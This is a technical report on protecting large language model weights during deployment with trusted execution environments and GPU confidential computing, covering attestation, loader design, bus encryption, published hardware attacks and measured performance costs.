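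Machine 3 failed the sample policy because it was in debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug enclave can decrypt an owner's weights, a machine with no TEE probably can too. A hardware flaw can also undermine the debug check. AMD (2026) disclosed that a privileged attacker could enable a debug interface on some EPYC chips and potentially read confidential data. AMD fixed the flaw in firmware, so requiring a minimum firmware version may protect the owner better here than checking the debug field in the report.

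The inference program is a larger problem. It runs inside the TEE next to the plaintext weights and processes prompts from strangers. It also depends on the Linux kernel, libraries such as PyTorch, and small programs that connect to the KMS or look up internet addresses. All of these read data from outside the TEE, often through a host that the attacker controls. A mistake in any of this code could expose the weights without changing the launch measurement.

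Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image and adding only the necessary libraries. They also point out that one loader can serve many models, so it might rarely need changes. That would make a thorough review practical, but a commercial service may have to change the loader more often, because it needs new code for new model architectures and faster inference. A limit on how much data can leave the machine, like the one RAND proposes, would help even if the review missed something.

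The owner can also approve a malicious image by accident. If an intruder controls the build environment, the system that turns source code into the finished image, they can add a few lines that copy the weights. The owner then measures the altered image and enters its hash in the policy as the approved value. Attestation now helps the intruder by ensuring that every node runs the altered version.

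Reproducible builds are the main defence. The owner and at least one other party each build the image from the same source code, on separate systems, and check that the results match byte for byte. An intruder would have to compromise all of those systems in the same way to go undetected. Compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image must all be reproducible. Where that isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code.

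Matching builds don't help if the malicious lines are in the source code, or if both parties download the same compromised compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that build tools for SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Owners therefore also need a review of the source code, including the libraries and build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties must be able to audit the source code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict. It says the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's code, and reserves source review, outside audits and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance. Deployments that put valuable weights on someone else's servers would seem to need it.

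### Premise 4: isolation holds after release

The key broker usually checks a node once, when the node loads the model. The weights may then stay there for months. Battering RAM shows how much can change after the check. Its interposer behaves like an ordinary part of the memory system while the machine starts, and the attacker switches it on afterwards. The researchers say in OffSeq's *New $50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Cloud Security Protections* that the device passes "all trust checks".

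An operator can also attack isolation with software alone. Shen and Qin list several recent examples on AMD. StackWarp exploits a fault in how processor cores coordinate to corrupt data or take over a program inside a CVM. Fabricked, from 2026, changes how the processor routes data during start-up. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to describe the same flaw, gives it a severity of 5.9 out of 10. AMD releases firmware and microcode updates for such flaws, and the owner can require them in the policy.

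Checking the version number isn't always enough, however. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a recent flaw that could let attackers run code in the SEV firmware. A separate bit in the platform information indicates the fix, but one of the version numbers for Milan stayed the same. A policy that compared only that number would accept machines without the fix.

Side channels are harder to rule out, because the attacker only has to observe the CVM from outside, without breaking its isolation. A hypervisor may be able to watch a CVM's ciphertext change, count processor events or measure power use. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. AMD's newest processors hide a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, though TEE.fail got around this with physical access.

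For a large language model, the DEK is probably a better target than the weights. A side channel that leaks one bit per second would reveal a 256-bit DEK in just over four minutes, but would take about 170,000 years to reveal 671 GB of weights. If a node erases the DEK as soon as it has decrypted the checkpoint, an attacker can obtain the key from it only during loading.

Re-attestation means asking a running node for new evidence, for instance every hour, and checking it against the current policy. As with an hourly KMS check-in, the software in the TEE erases the weights if it gets no approval. The operator can force a shutdown by blocking the messages, but it could also do so by switching off the server.

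Re-attestation is most useful when the policy changes. Suppose AMD publishes a fix and the owner raises the minimum firmware version to 25. With hourly re-attestation, a node on version 24 has to stop within about an hour, instead of serving until its next restart. AMD allows some firmware updates on a running machine, so the node might be able to install the fix and keep its weights. If the flaw isn't urgent, the owner should give operators time to do this, since all 50 nodes could otherwise erase the model in the same hour.

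Re-attestation is much less useful for catching a thief. Compromising the inference program doesn't change the launch measurement, so the thief could answer the hourly request with valid evidence. Even if the new evidence did reveal the attack, the thief could copy 450 GB, about two thirds of the model, in an hour over a 1 gigabit per second line. And if the thief controls the software in the TEE, they can ignore the instruction to erase the rest.

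### Which attackers remain

| Premise | Whom it excludes if it is true | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The signing key is still in genuine hardware | Someone imitating a TEE with ordinary software | Someone with physical access to an accepted processor; on EPYC Milan, also a host administrator |
| 2. The evidence describes the recipient | A host that passes on another machine's evidence | Someone with an extracted CPU key, or a host exploiting a weak protocol |
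| 3. The software keeps the weights inside | An operator who wants to run a modified image | Someone who finds a flaw in an accepted image, or who controls its build or approval |
| 4. Isolation holds after release | A host administrator who tries to read the CVM's memory | An operator with a new processor flaw, a side channel or an interposer |

NVIDIA's own statement is fairly close to this table. NVIDIA says its design protects against a host administrator reading the guest's memory, theft of unencrypted weights from disk, and standard debugging tools. It excludes physical attacks, side channels and compromised key-release administrators, as well as vulnerable inference code and a malicious image from the model provider. Meeting the four premises wouldn't stop a compromised administrator either. NVIDIA lists nearly the same exclusions for its container-based design.

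The list doesn't include flaws in the CPU's firmware, such as the one Shen and Qin exploited. An owner could conclude from NVIDIA's statement that a host administrator without physical access is harmless, which isn't true on a Milan server.

A passed attestation is a good reason to release the key to a server in a large cloud company's data centre if the model's owner mainly fears remote administrators, accepts only listed processors and keeps the policy up to date. It is a much weaker reason when the servers belong to a customer the owner doesn't trust, because that customer can open the server, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000. The owner would then need someone independent to guard or inspect the machines, or would have to accept the risk that the customer takes the weights.

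## Decryption in host memory, and where plaintext first appears

The key broker sends the node a 32-byte DEK, but the 671 GB of weights are still ciphertext. Software must then decrypt them, and anyone who can read the memory it uses can read the weights. The first point of plaintext is the earliest place after storage where a program can read the weights without the key. It may differ from where the key arrives, because one chip could receive the DEK and another could decrypt the weights. It is also rarely where the plaintext stays longest, which is usually GPU memory.

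### Five designs compared

| Design | First point of plaintext | Who can read the weights there | What the operator's administrator finds in a copy of host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side encryption, ordinary host | The storage service's servers | The storage provider, and anyone whose credential allows a download | Plaintext |
| Client-side encryption, ordinary host | Host memory | Anyone with administrator rights on the host or its hypervisor | Plaintext |
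| Confidential virtual machine (CVM) | The CVM's memory | Software inside the CVM, and anyone who breaks its isolation | Ciphertext |
| Virtual machine isolated by its hypervisor, accelerator without a TEE | The virtual machine's memory | The loader, and anyone who controls the hypervisor or can tap the hardware | Plaintext |
| Decryption only inside the accelerator | The accelerator's memory | Programs on the accelerator, and anyone who breaks its isolation | Ciphertext |

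With server-side encryption, downloading the checkpoint into a CVM would protect the weights from the node's administrators, but the storage provider would already have handled the plaintext.

With client-side encryption, plaintext weights first appear on the node, where an administrator may need very little skill to read them. *Tessera* (2026), which presents a system for protecting models on small devices, reports a test on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer whose CPU and accelerator share one memory. The test recovered all the weights of three small models through /dev/mem, a Linux file that gives an administrator access to physical memory, without exploiting any flaw. Many servers restrict that file, but whoever runs the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's memory by other means.

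With a CVM, plaintext also first appears on the node, but the CPU's memory encryption hides it from the hypervisor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that each CVM has its own temporary key for this encryption.

Anthropic's 2025 design gives up that protection against the hypervisor. Anthropic wrote that features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established. The design's loader runs on a separate virtual machine and appears to the rest of the inference server as a "virtual accelerator", so engineers can keep changing the rest of the server without exposing the weights.

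NVIDIA's design makes the opposite tradeoff from Anthropic's. The hardware keeps the hypervisor out of the CVM, but every component that can access plaintext weights has to be inside it, including a large inference program such as vLLM. An owner who distrusts its compute provider needs the CVM, but one who trusts the provider and worries about bugs in the inference program might prefer Anthropic's approach.

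An accelerator without a TEE exposes the weights again after the loader sends them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that attaching such an accelerator to a TEE on the CPU is not "airtight", since the weights cross to it unencrypted. They suggest hardware rules that let only the TEE's processor cores use the accelerator, and accelerator memory that the CPU can write to but not read. *CloakLM* (2026) describes two attacks that work even if the owner fully trusts the virtual machine. Another GPU on the same high-speed link could read the accelerator's memory or intercept its traffic, and someone in the building could attach a snooping device to the bus and reconstruct the weights. The paper proposes scrambling the layout of the weights in GPU memory, which could make a stolen copy harder to use but doesn't change where plaintext first appears.

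Tessera decrypts weights just before use, directly into the accelerator's on-chip memory, so even the device's main memory holds only ciphertext. On-chip memory is too small to hold a large model, so the chip has to decrypt the weights again each time it needs them. Data-centre GPUs normally keep the whole decrypted model in the larger memory packaged with the chip.

### What the loader does

The loader is the program that turns the encrypted checkpoint into tensors on the GPUs. For the example checkpoint, with its 9,999 chunks of 64 MiB, it could work like this:

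1. Read. The loader requests several chunks at once from object storage or a local disk and puts the ciphertext in buffers.
2. Check. It builds the label it expects for each chunk and checks the tag. GCM computes the tag from the ciphertext, so the loader can do this before decrypting anything. Many encryption libraries combine the two steps and report a bad tag only at the end, and the loader then has to hold back the plaintext until it has the result.
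3. Decrypt. It applies the DEK and can write the plaintext over the ciphertext in the same buffer.
4. Parse. It finds the tensors in the plaintext. Safetensors, a common file format for weights, begins with the length of a header, and the header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. A matrix of 7,168 by 18,432 one-byte weights takes up 132 MB, so it usually covers parts of three chunks, which the loader has to join.
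5. Stage. It copies each GPU's share of the tensor into pinned memory. An operating system can normally move a program's memory or write it to disk, but it leaves pinned memory in place, so a device can read from it directly.
6. Reuse. Once the GPU has its copy, the loader overwrites the buffers with the next chunks.

On an ordinary host with client-side encryption, step 3 is the first point of plaintext, and step 5 creates another plaintext copy.

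Gu and colleagues explain that staging is different in a CVM because devices can't read its private memory. The GPU driver in the CVM encrypts the data again and places it in a bounce buffer, memory that the host can also read. If faulty software put plaintext in that buffer, the host could copy it, even if the CPU's isolation was working and the node had passed attestation.

Such a node therefore uses three kinds of encryption for the weights. The owner's DEK protects the checkpoint, the CPU's key protects the CVM's memory, and session keys shared by the driver and the GPU protect the transfer. *PipeLLM* (2024), a system for speeding up confidential inference, also distinguishes the CVM's memory encryption from the AES-GCM encryption between the CVM and the GPU. Only the CPU's isolation protects the weights from the host after the DEK's encryption is removed and before the bus encryption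 is added.

### Memory-mapped files and the page cache

Many inference programs memory-map a safetensors file instead of reading it in chunks. The operating system presents the file as a range of memory and reads each part from disk when the program first uses it. It keeps those parts in its page cache, an area of memory for recently read file data, so eight processes, one per GPU, can share a single cached copy.

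Mapping an encrypted file gives the program ciphertext, so the loader has to decrypt it into other memory. Engineers who don't want to modify the inference program may instead give it something that looks like an ordinary file:

- They can decrypt the checkpoint to a local disk and map the result. This leaves 671 GB of plaintext on the disk and can put up to 671 GB more in the page cache.
- They can decrypt it to a RAM disk, a file system that keeps its files in memory. There is no deliberate copy on the physical disk, but 671 GB of plaintext stays in host memory until somebody deletes the files.
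- They can store the files on an encrypted disk and mount it. The disk then holds only ciphertext, but the page cache fills with plaintext.

The plaintext of an encrypted disk first appears in whichever operating system unlocks it. If the CVM unlocks the disk, the plaintext page cache is inside the CVM. If the host unlocks the disk and passes it to the CVM as an ordinary drive, the host handles the plaintext first and may cache it too. The host's administrator can then copy the weights before they reach the CVM.

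A CVM can also accidentally expose plaintext to the host through swap. When Linux runs short of memory, it can move some of the contents, including files on the usual kind of RAM disk, to a swap area on disk. The host normally provides the CVM's virtual disk, so the host's administrator can read anything the CVM swaps there unencrypted. The owner can prevent this by approving only images that disable or encrypt swap. The same precaution applies to temporary files.

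### Direct reads from storage to the GPU

With NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, a drive or network card can write straight into GPU memory. This avoids the copy in host memory and can make loading faster, but it conflicts with CPU decryption because the data never reaches the CPU.

The GPU therefore receives exactly what is in storage. If the owner stores plaintext so that direct reads work, the weights are not encrypted at rest. If the owner stores ciphertext, either the GPU has to obtain the DEK and run AES-GCM itself, or the data has to go through the CPU, which removes the advantage of a direct read.

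In GPU confidential mode, an ordinary drive also can't deliver a chunk to the GPU's protected memory, because it doesn't have the session keys that the GPU and CVM agreed on. Gu and colleagues describe copy engines on the GPU that use these keys to decrypt and check everything entering that memory. The CVM could still pass the chunk on without decrypting it, by adding the session encryption on top of the owner's. A program on the GPU would then need the DEK to remove the inner layer.

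### How much plaintext is in host memory at once

Suppose the loader streams the checkpoint, with 16 chunks in decryption, two pinned buffers of 64 MiB for each of the eight GPUs, and eight partly joined matrices of 132 MB. The peak amount of plaintext is:

(16 + 16) × 67.1 MB + 8 × 132 MB ≈ 3.2 GB

The loader can send larger tensors in parts, so they needn't raise this total. The other methods need far more memory:

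| Method | Peak plaintext in host memory |
|---|---|
| Eight processes that each decrypt the whole checkpoint | 5,368 GB |
| Whole checkpoint, then a second copy as separate tensors | 1,342 GB |
| Whole checkpoint, decrypted in place | 671 GB |
| Checkpoint split into 160 files, eight decrypted at a time | 34 GB |
| Streaming in 64 MiB chunks | 3.2 GB |

Streaming need not slow the load. If one CPU core decrypts 3 GB per second, five cores can keep up with the example's 12.5 GB per second network link. The loader could then finish soon after the 54-second download, provided the transfer to the GPUs keeps up. With whole-file decryption, it would start decrypting only after the download ended.

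A single copy of the host's memory contains about 0.5% of the weights during a streamed load, and all of them after whole-file decryption. But on an ordinary host, a copy made during streaming would also contain the DEK, which the loader needs until it has decrypted the last chunk. An administrator who finds the DEK can download the ciphertext and decrypt all 671 GB elsewhere.

Streaming is therefore a weak defence against a determined administrator. It is more useful against accidents, such as a crash that makes the operating system write the program's memory to a file. The 3.2 GB estimate applies only if the loader decrypts the weights itself. If it reads from a mounted encrypted disk instead, the page cache can still accumulate all 671 GB.

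### One TEE or two

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver weights to an accelerator that has its own TEE. In the single-TEE design, only the accelerator can obtain the key. The accelerator either generates a key that never leaves it or gets one from a KMS that checks its attestation. The CPU forwards ciphertext like a network router, so programs on the CPU don't need to run in a TEE.

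In the two-TEE design, the CPU and the accelerator share an encrypted channel. A program on the CPU decrypts the weights with the DEK, then encrypts them again and sends them through the channel to the accelerator, which decrypts them a second time. Because the program handles plaintext, it must also run in a TEE. The weights first appear in plaintext in the memory of the CPU's TEE.

The single-TEE design keeps plaintext weights out of the CPU's memory. An interposer on the node's memory modules, like the one in the TEE.fail attack, would capture only weights that the owner had encrypted with AES-GCM. A bug in the host's operating system wouldn't expose the weights either.

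In return, the accelerator has to attest itself, receive the key, check the tags and control which programs it runs. Without that control, an untrusted host could submit a program that copies the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks of accelerator TEEs. Anthropic's virtual accelerator addresses it by accepting only programs signed by its build server, after several engineers have reviewed the code. A chip that enforced a similar rule would need a way for the owner to approve new programs whenever the inference software changed.

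Confidential computing on NVIDIA's current GPUs uses two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype for private chat on an H100 and explained that the CPU has to be an enclave too, because the CPU process handles the model weights. Red Hat's design also decrypts the weights in the CPU's TEE, then encrypts them again for the bus and decrypts them in a protected region of GPU memory.

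### OpenAI's 2024 proposal and what has shipped since

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 3, 2024) calls for AI accelerators with built-in protection for weights. Such GPUs could prove that they are genuine, keep weights encrypted until the weights are "staged and loaded on the GPU", and let owners encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs. A thief who broke into the host or the storage would then find only ciphertext. OpenAI described confidential computing on GPUs as promising but still immature, and warned that its success was far from certain.

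GPU attestation was already arriving with the H100, and the main change since has been scale. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but its confidential mode supported only one GPU at a time. Their CVM therefore had 80 GB of GPU memory, too little for the 671 GB example. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the newer HGX B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs in confidential mode and encrypt the links between them. In a March 3, 2026 release, the cloud company Corvex reported that it had verified a production deployment on B200 systems, with attestation of both the CPU and the GPUs.

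Large companies have also deployed related systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own accelerators. These services are mainly meant to keep users' data private, but the post argues that the same architecture can protect weights.

NVIDIA's published designs still don't fully implement the second and third parts of OpenAI's proposal. NVIDIA describes releasing the model key to the CVM rather than to a particular GPU, and software in the CVM then decrypts the weights. The weights stay hidden from the host until they reach the GPU, which covers much of what OpenAI wanted. But if "encrypted until loaded" means that no CPU ever handles the plaintext, these designs don't meet the requirement.

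### Corvex's claim about system memory

In a March 12, 2026 press release, Corvex (2026) said that its Secure Model Weights product keeps plaintext weights only in protected GPU memory during inference, and that they are "never present in system RAM". The product runs on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX on the CPU. Taken literally, Corvex's claim is that the plaintext passes through only one TEE, on hardware that NVIDIA documents with two.

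NVIDIA writes that weights are readable "only inside protected CPU/GPU memory", so its standard design allows plaintext in the CVM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers the same combination of TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode and also includes the CPU among the places where the hardware protects the weights. A talk listed by CC Summit (2026) presents a design that decrypts weights only inside CPU TEEs. The design uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that Corvex also builds on.

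Corvex's claim is still possible. The CVM could forward the encrypted chunks under a second layer of encryption, and a program on the GPU could decrypt them with the DEK. This would fit Corvex's statement in the press release that the private key for receiving the model key never exists outside the GPU's protected memory. That would let the GPU obtain the DEK without exposing it to the CPU. Corvex would have had to write the key exchange and the decryption as GPU programs, which seems feasible.

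"System RAM" in the release might also loosely mean memory that the host can read. Under TDX, the memory chips hold ciphertext, so a company could say there is no plaintext in RAM even if software in the CVM decrypts every weight. That would be NVIDIA's standard arrangement, and the statement that plaintext exists only in GPU memory would be wrong. Corvex's March 3 release doesn't settle this, since it says only that models must be decrypted "in memory" to run.

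There appears to be no public technical paper or independent test of the product, so for now the claim rests on the vendor's description of its patent-pending system. A tester with access to the inside of the CVM could check it fairly easily by encrypting a checkpoint that contains a recognisable pattern, loading it, and searching the CVM's memory for the pattern throughout the load. Finding the pattern would disprove the claim, and failing to find it would be good evidence for the claim, though a search could miss plaintext present for only a fraction of a second.

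Even if Corvex is right, the owner still has to trust the software in the CVM. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so compromising it undermines the GPU's protection too. An intruder there could start a GPU program that copies the decrypted weights back. GPU-only decryption would still prevent a thief from reading the weights from the CPU's memory during loading, for example with an interposer. Owners who need that protection should ask Corvex where the decryption program runs and which chip receives the DEK.

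## Moving the weights over the bus into GPU memory

After decrypting the checkpoint, the loader copies 84 GB of weights to each of the eight GPUs over PCIe, the bus that connects a server's CPU to its GPUs, drives and network cards. Each GPU fetches the weights from host memory by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU in each read. In a GPU's ordinary mode, the weights cross the bus as plaintext, so a device attached to the bus could record all of them.

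The host's administrator doesn't need such a device, because a GPU exposes its control registers and memory to the host through windows. Gu and colleagues explain that in ordinary mode an administrator can freely read and change both through these windows, even if the data came from a CVM. GPU confidential mode encrypts the transfer and closes most of the windows.

### One piece of the model on its way to the GPU

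Gu and colleagues reconstructed how an H100 does this from NVIDIA's open-source drivers, its patents and their own experiments. For the example's weights, the transfer would look like this:

1. Session keys. The GPU driver in the CVM and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a standard protocol called SPDM. They derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 belong to the GPU's copy engines, the units that move data into and out of its memory. There are eight copy engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for ordinary programs and the operating system.
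2. Encryption. Software in the CVM encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer, which the host can also read.
3. Transfer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. Decryption. The copy engine checks the tag and writes the plaintext to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
5. Next piece. The IV increases by one after each piece. If the host sends an old piece again, its tag doesn't match.

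In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid measured about 517 kB per piece on a B200, a newer GPU than the H100. At that size, each GPU's 84 GB would move in about 162,000 pieces.

The weights reach GPU memory through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which makes this the one route that Gu and colleagues couldn't fully inspect. They saw the software collect the copy engines' keys and call an encryption library, and they inferred the rest. Asad and Grunseid later counted the library's decryption calls while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB back to its CVM. The calls covered 8.44 GiB, so the bulk data was evidently encrypted, not only the commands. A model load moves data in the opposite direction, but it would be surprising if NVIDIA encrypted only one direction.

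### The firewall, and what the host can still see

In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host's window onto the protected region and hides most control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register window on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million of its positions. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 returned a value. In confidential mode, 1,042 did, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA hasn't published what the remaining registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they must stay readable.

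The GPU also restricts its own programs. Once a compute unit has accessed the protected region, it can't access memory outside that region. A copy engine encrypts whatever it moves out. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't simply write plaintext weights to memory the host can read. However, an intruder inside the CVM has the keys to decrypt what the copy engine sends.

Some information still leaks because the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers. The host can see when commands arrive and could repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The timing of certain small transfers also depends on their size. Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers. None of the leaks they found exposes a weight. Estimating the model's size from the traffic tells the host little, since the size of the encrypted checkpoint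 already reveals it.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Accounts of confidential mode disagree about what happens to the weights after step 4. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted on the CPU, on the links and "in GPU memory". NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes the technology as "encrypting application code, models, and data in use". But according to *CloakLM*, the weights sit as plaintext in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory packaged with the GPU. The hardware controls who may read them.

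The evidence suggests that H100 and B200 generation GPUs hold the weights in memory as plaintext. Gu and colleagues state that a GPU can only process code and data that are in plaintext in its memory. *CloakLM* cites the same paper under its earlier title, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, so it isn't independent evidence. It adds, as a reason for using plaintext, that a GPU reads its weights on every pass through the model and encrypting HBM would make each read too slow.

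Neither argument is conclusive. A GPU could in principle decrypt its memory as it reads it, as the CPU does for a CVM. But when Asad and Grunseid list what confidential mode encrypts, they include the PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between GPUs, but not HBM, so their introduction seems loosely worded. NVIDIA uses the phrase "data in use" just as loosely, to describe the whole protected environment rather than the contents of the memory chips.

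Public descriptions of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, don't establish whether it encrypts data stored in HBM. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security domain and "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus. A bus carries data between chips, so encrypting every bus doesn't mean that data stored in HBM is encrypted. An owner should assume that the weights are in HBM as plaintext until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

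| Generation | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs | In HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | AES-GCM through bounce buffers | Plaintext | Plaintext behind access control |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | AES-GCM through bounce buffers | Encrypted | Plaintext behind access control |
| Rubin | Reportedly encrypted | Reportedly encrypted | "Protected", with no public claim of encryption |

The third column matters for the running example if the node has eight H200s. NVIDIA has since lifted the one-GPU limit on Hopper with a mode called Protected PCIe. Gu and colleagues say this mode leaves NVLink, the fast link between the GPUs, unencrypted for speed. During serving, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results. But some loaders send weights to one GPU, which passes them on to the others, and on a Hopper node those weights would cross NVLink as plaintext. The owner can avoid this by approving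 only a loader that sends each GPU its own share over PCIe.

Although the weights in HBM are plaintext, HBM is harder to probe than server memory. The TEE.fail attack used an interposer under a memory module, which was possible because server memory plugs into a slot. HBM sits in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues consider likely to destroy the chip. Each GPU also holds only an eighth of the model, so the attacker would have to succeed on eight GPUs to get all the weights.

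A software or firmware flaw is probably the greater danger, because anyone who gets past a GPU's access control can read the weights straight away.

### What researchers recovered from unprotected GPUs

In Hermes, published in 2021, researchers recorded the PCIe traffic between a host and its GPU in the ordinary mode and rebuilt a neural network from it without any loss. Gu and colleagues cite Hermes as proof that such reconstruction is feasible, and add that encrypting the bus makes it harder.

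The second attack, TunnelS, is less certain. *CloakLM* says it copies the contents of HBM over an otherwise idle PCIe bus without interrupting the model, and cites a 2023 paper. That paper's title is about isolation in MIG, NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU among several users, and Gu and colleagues cite it for problems with that isolation. *CloakLM* may be overstating what the 2023 paper showed.

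In its own experiment, which doesn't depend on that reference, *CloakLM* took memory dumps from L40S GPUs running vLLM and tried to rebuild a working model from them. The attack started with the model's architecture and one correct answer to test against. Within about eight hours, it had reassembled up to 11 GB, or 16 layers of a Llama model. This worked because vLLM and PyTorch, the library underneath it, place weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order.

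*CloakLM*'s defence removes that order. It loads the layers in a random sequence, scatters the weights over GPU memory in pages of 2 MB, and keeps the bus busy with dummy traffic. The inference program still finds every weight, because the GPU translates the addresses. The results were good against the attacks tested:

- The share of the weights stored in unbroken stretches fell from over 90% to under 3%.
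- The researchers could no longer rebuild even 64 MB of a model within eight hours.
- A model rebuilt from bus traffic dropped from about 90% accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. This was a small classifier with two possible answers, and the researchers simulated the recording instead of tapping a real bus.
- Copying 48 GB out of a GPU took over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

The defence had no measurable effect on the speed of answers when it rearranged the pages only occasionally. The dummy traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds to that of one with 30 billion.

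The last result in the list is the least useful to an owner, because even at the slower rate a thief could copy the 84 GB on one GPU in about a quarter of an hour, and the weights may be there for weeks. The scattering is a stronger obstacle, but the dump still contains every weight in plaintext, and the experiment tested only one way of putting the pages back in order. *CloakLM* aims to make theft harder and doesn't claim to keep the weights secret. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, or who can read the table that records where each page went.

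That rules it out as a substitute for confidential mode in the running example, where the operator controls the hypervisor. It would suit an owner who trusts the virtual machine but rents GPUs without a confidential mode and worries about other tenants or a device on the bus. *CloakLM* also says that few services use confidential computing because it makes them 10 to 20% slower. Newer measurements on B200s suggest that most of this slowdown is avoidable.

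### How long an encrypted load takes

Asad and Grunseid tested one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. They ran each workload twice from identical disks, once in a TDX CVM with the GPUs in confidential mode and once with both features off. They restarted the server between runs, after an early test without a restart had shown a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%.

The server's Xeon CPU could send about 10 GB per second to a GPU with encryption, compared with 51.6 GB per second without it. The CPU limits the encrypted rate because NVIDIA's software encrypts the data for each GPU on a single core, and one core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second. Using more threads lowered the rate to one GPU, which fell to 5.4 GB per second with 16 threads.

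Elsewhere the paper gives the encrypted rate as 3.5 GB per second and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure is better supported because it appears in two separate series of measurements. The table applies all three rates to the 671 GB example.

| Rate to each GPU | Eight GPUs at once | One GPU after another |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, no encryption | 1.6 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, encrypted | 8.4 seconds | 67 seconds |
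| 3.5 GB/s, encrypted (lower figure) | 24 seconds | 192 seconds |

The middle column is based on the assumption that eight sessions on eight cores are eight times as fast as one. Asad and Grunseid recommend scaling across GPUs this way, but they report rates only for a single GPU. Host memory also has to supply all eight transfers at once, which is most demanding without encryption.

Bus encryption should add almost no delay on a node that downloads the model first. The download takes 54 seconds at 12.5 GB per second, so a streaming loader has to send each GPU only about 1.6 GB per second, and even the lowest rate in the table is twice that. The delay becomes noticeable if the loader fills the GPUs one after another, which takes 67 seconds and so outlasts the download, or if the checkpoint is already on the node and the operator wants to switch models in a few seconds.

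The size of each copy affects transfer speed more than encryption does. The B200 received 9.6 GB per second in copies of 64 MB but only 0.13 GB per second in copies of 4 KB, because every copy has a fixed set-up time. At the lower rate, 84 GB would take almost 11 minutes. A loader that handles the checkpoint in 64 MiB chunks avoids this slowdown if it doesn't split them further before the transfer.

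### What confidential mode costs during serving

Once loaded, the weights stay in GPU memory and don't cross the bus again, so the 10 GB per second limit hardly matters during serving. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption took only 0.5% of CPU time while the model was generating output.

The first is giving the GPU work. To produce the next token, the CPU tells the GPU to run many small programs, and each instruction goes through the encrypted command channel. This adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. In a vLLM test with a model of 9 billion weights, each step needed about 185 instructions:

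185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of GPU operations in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph and start it with one instruction. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. A large batch also helps because more users share each step.

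The second slowdown comes from the links between GPUs. When eight GPUs share a model, they exchange partial results for every token, and Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. Direct copies between GPUs were 11 to 18% slower. The paper reports a 10% slowdown for the operation that adds up results from all the GPUs, but its figures (156 GB per second instead of 185) work out at 16%. The effect on users is much smaller because the GPUs spend most of their time on other work.

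SGLang, another common inference program, normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, everything else has to wait for this copy. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34 to 39% with the standard version of SGLang on one B200. A patch that moves the copy to a separate thread reduced the loss to under 1% in most tests, though the loss reached 6.5% for long prompts with long answers.

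| Test | GPUs | Output lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | One B200 | 34 to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | One B200 | Usually under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, well configured | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, well configured | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, NVIDIA's own test | B300s | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | One H100 | 15 to 17% |

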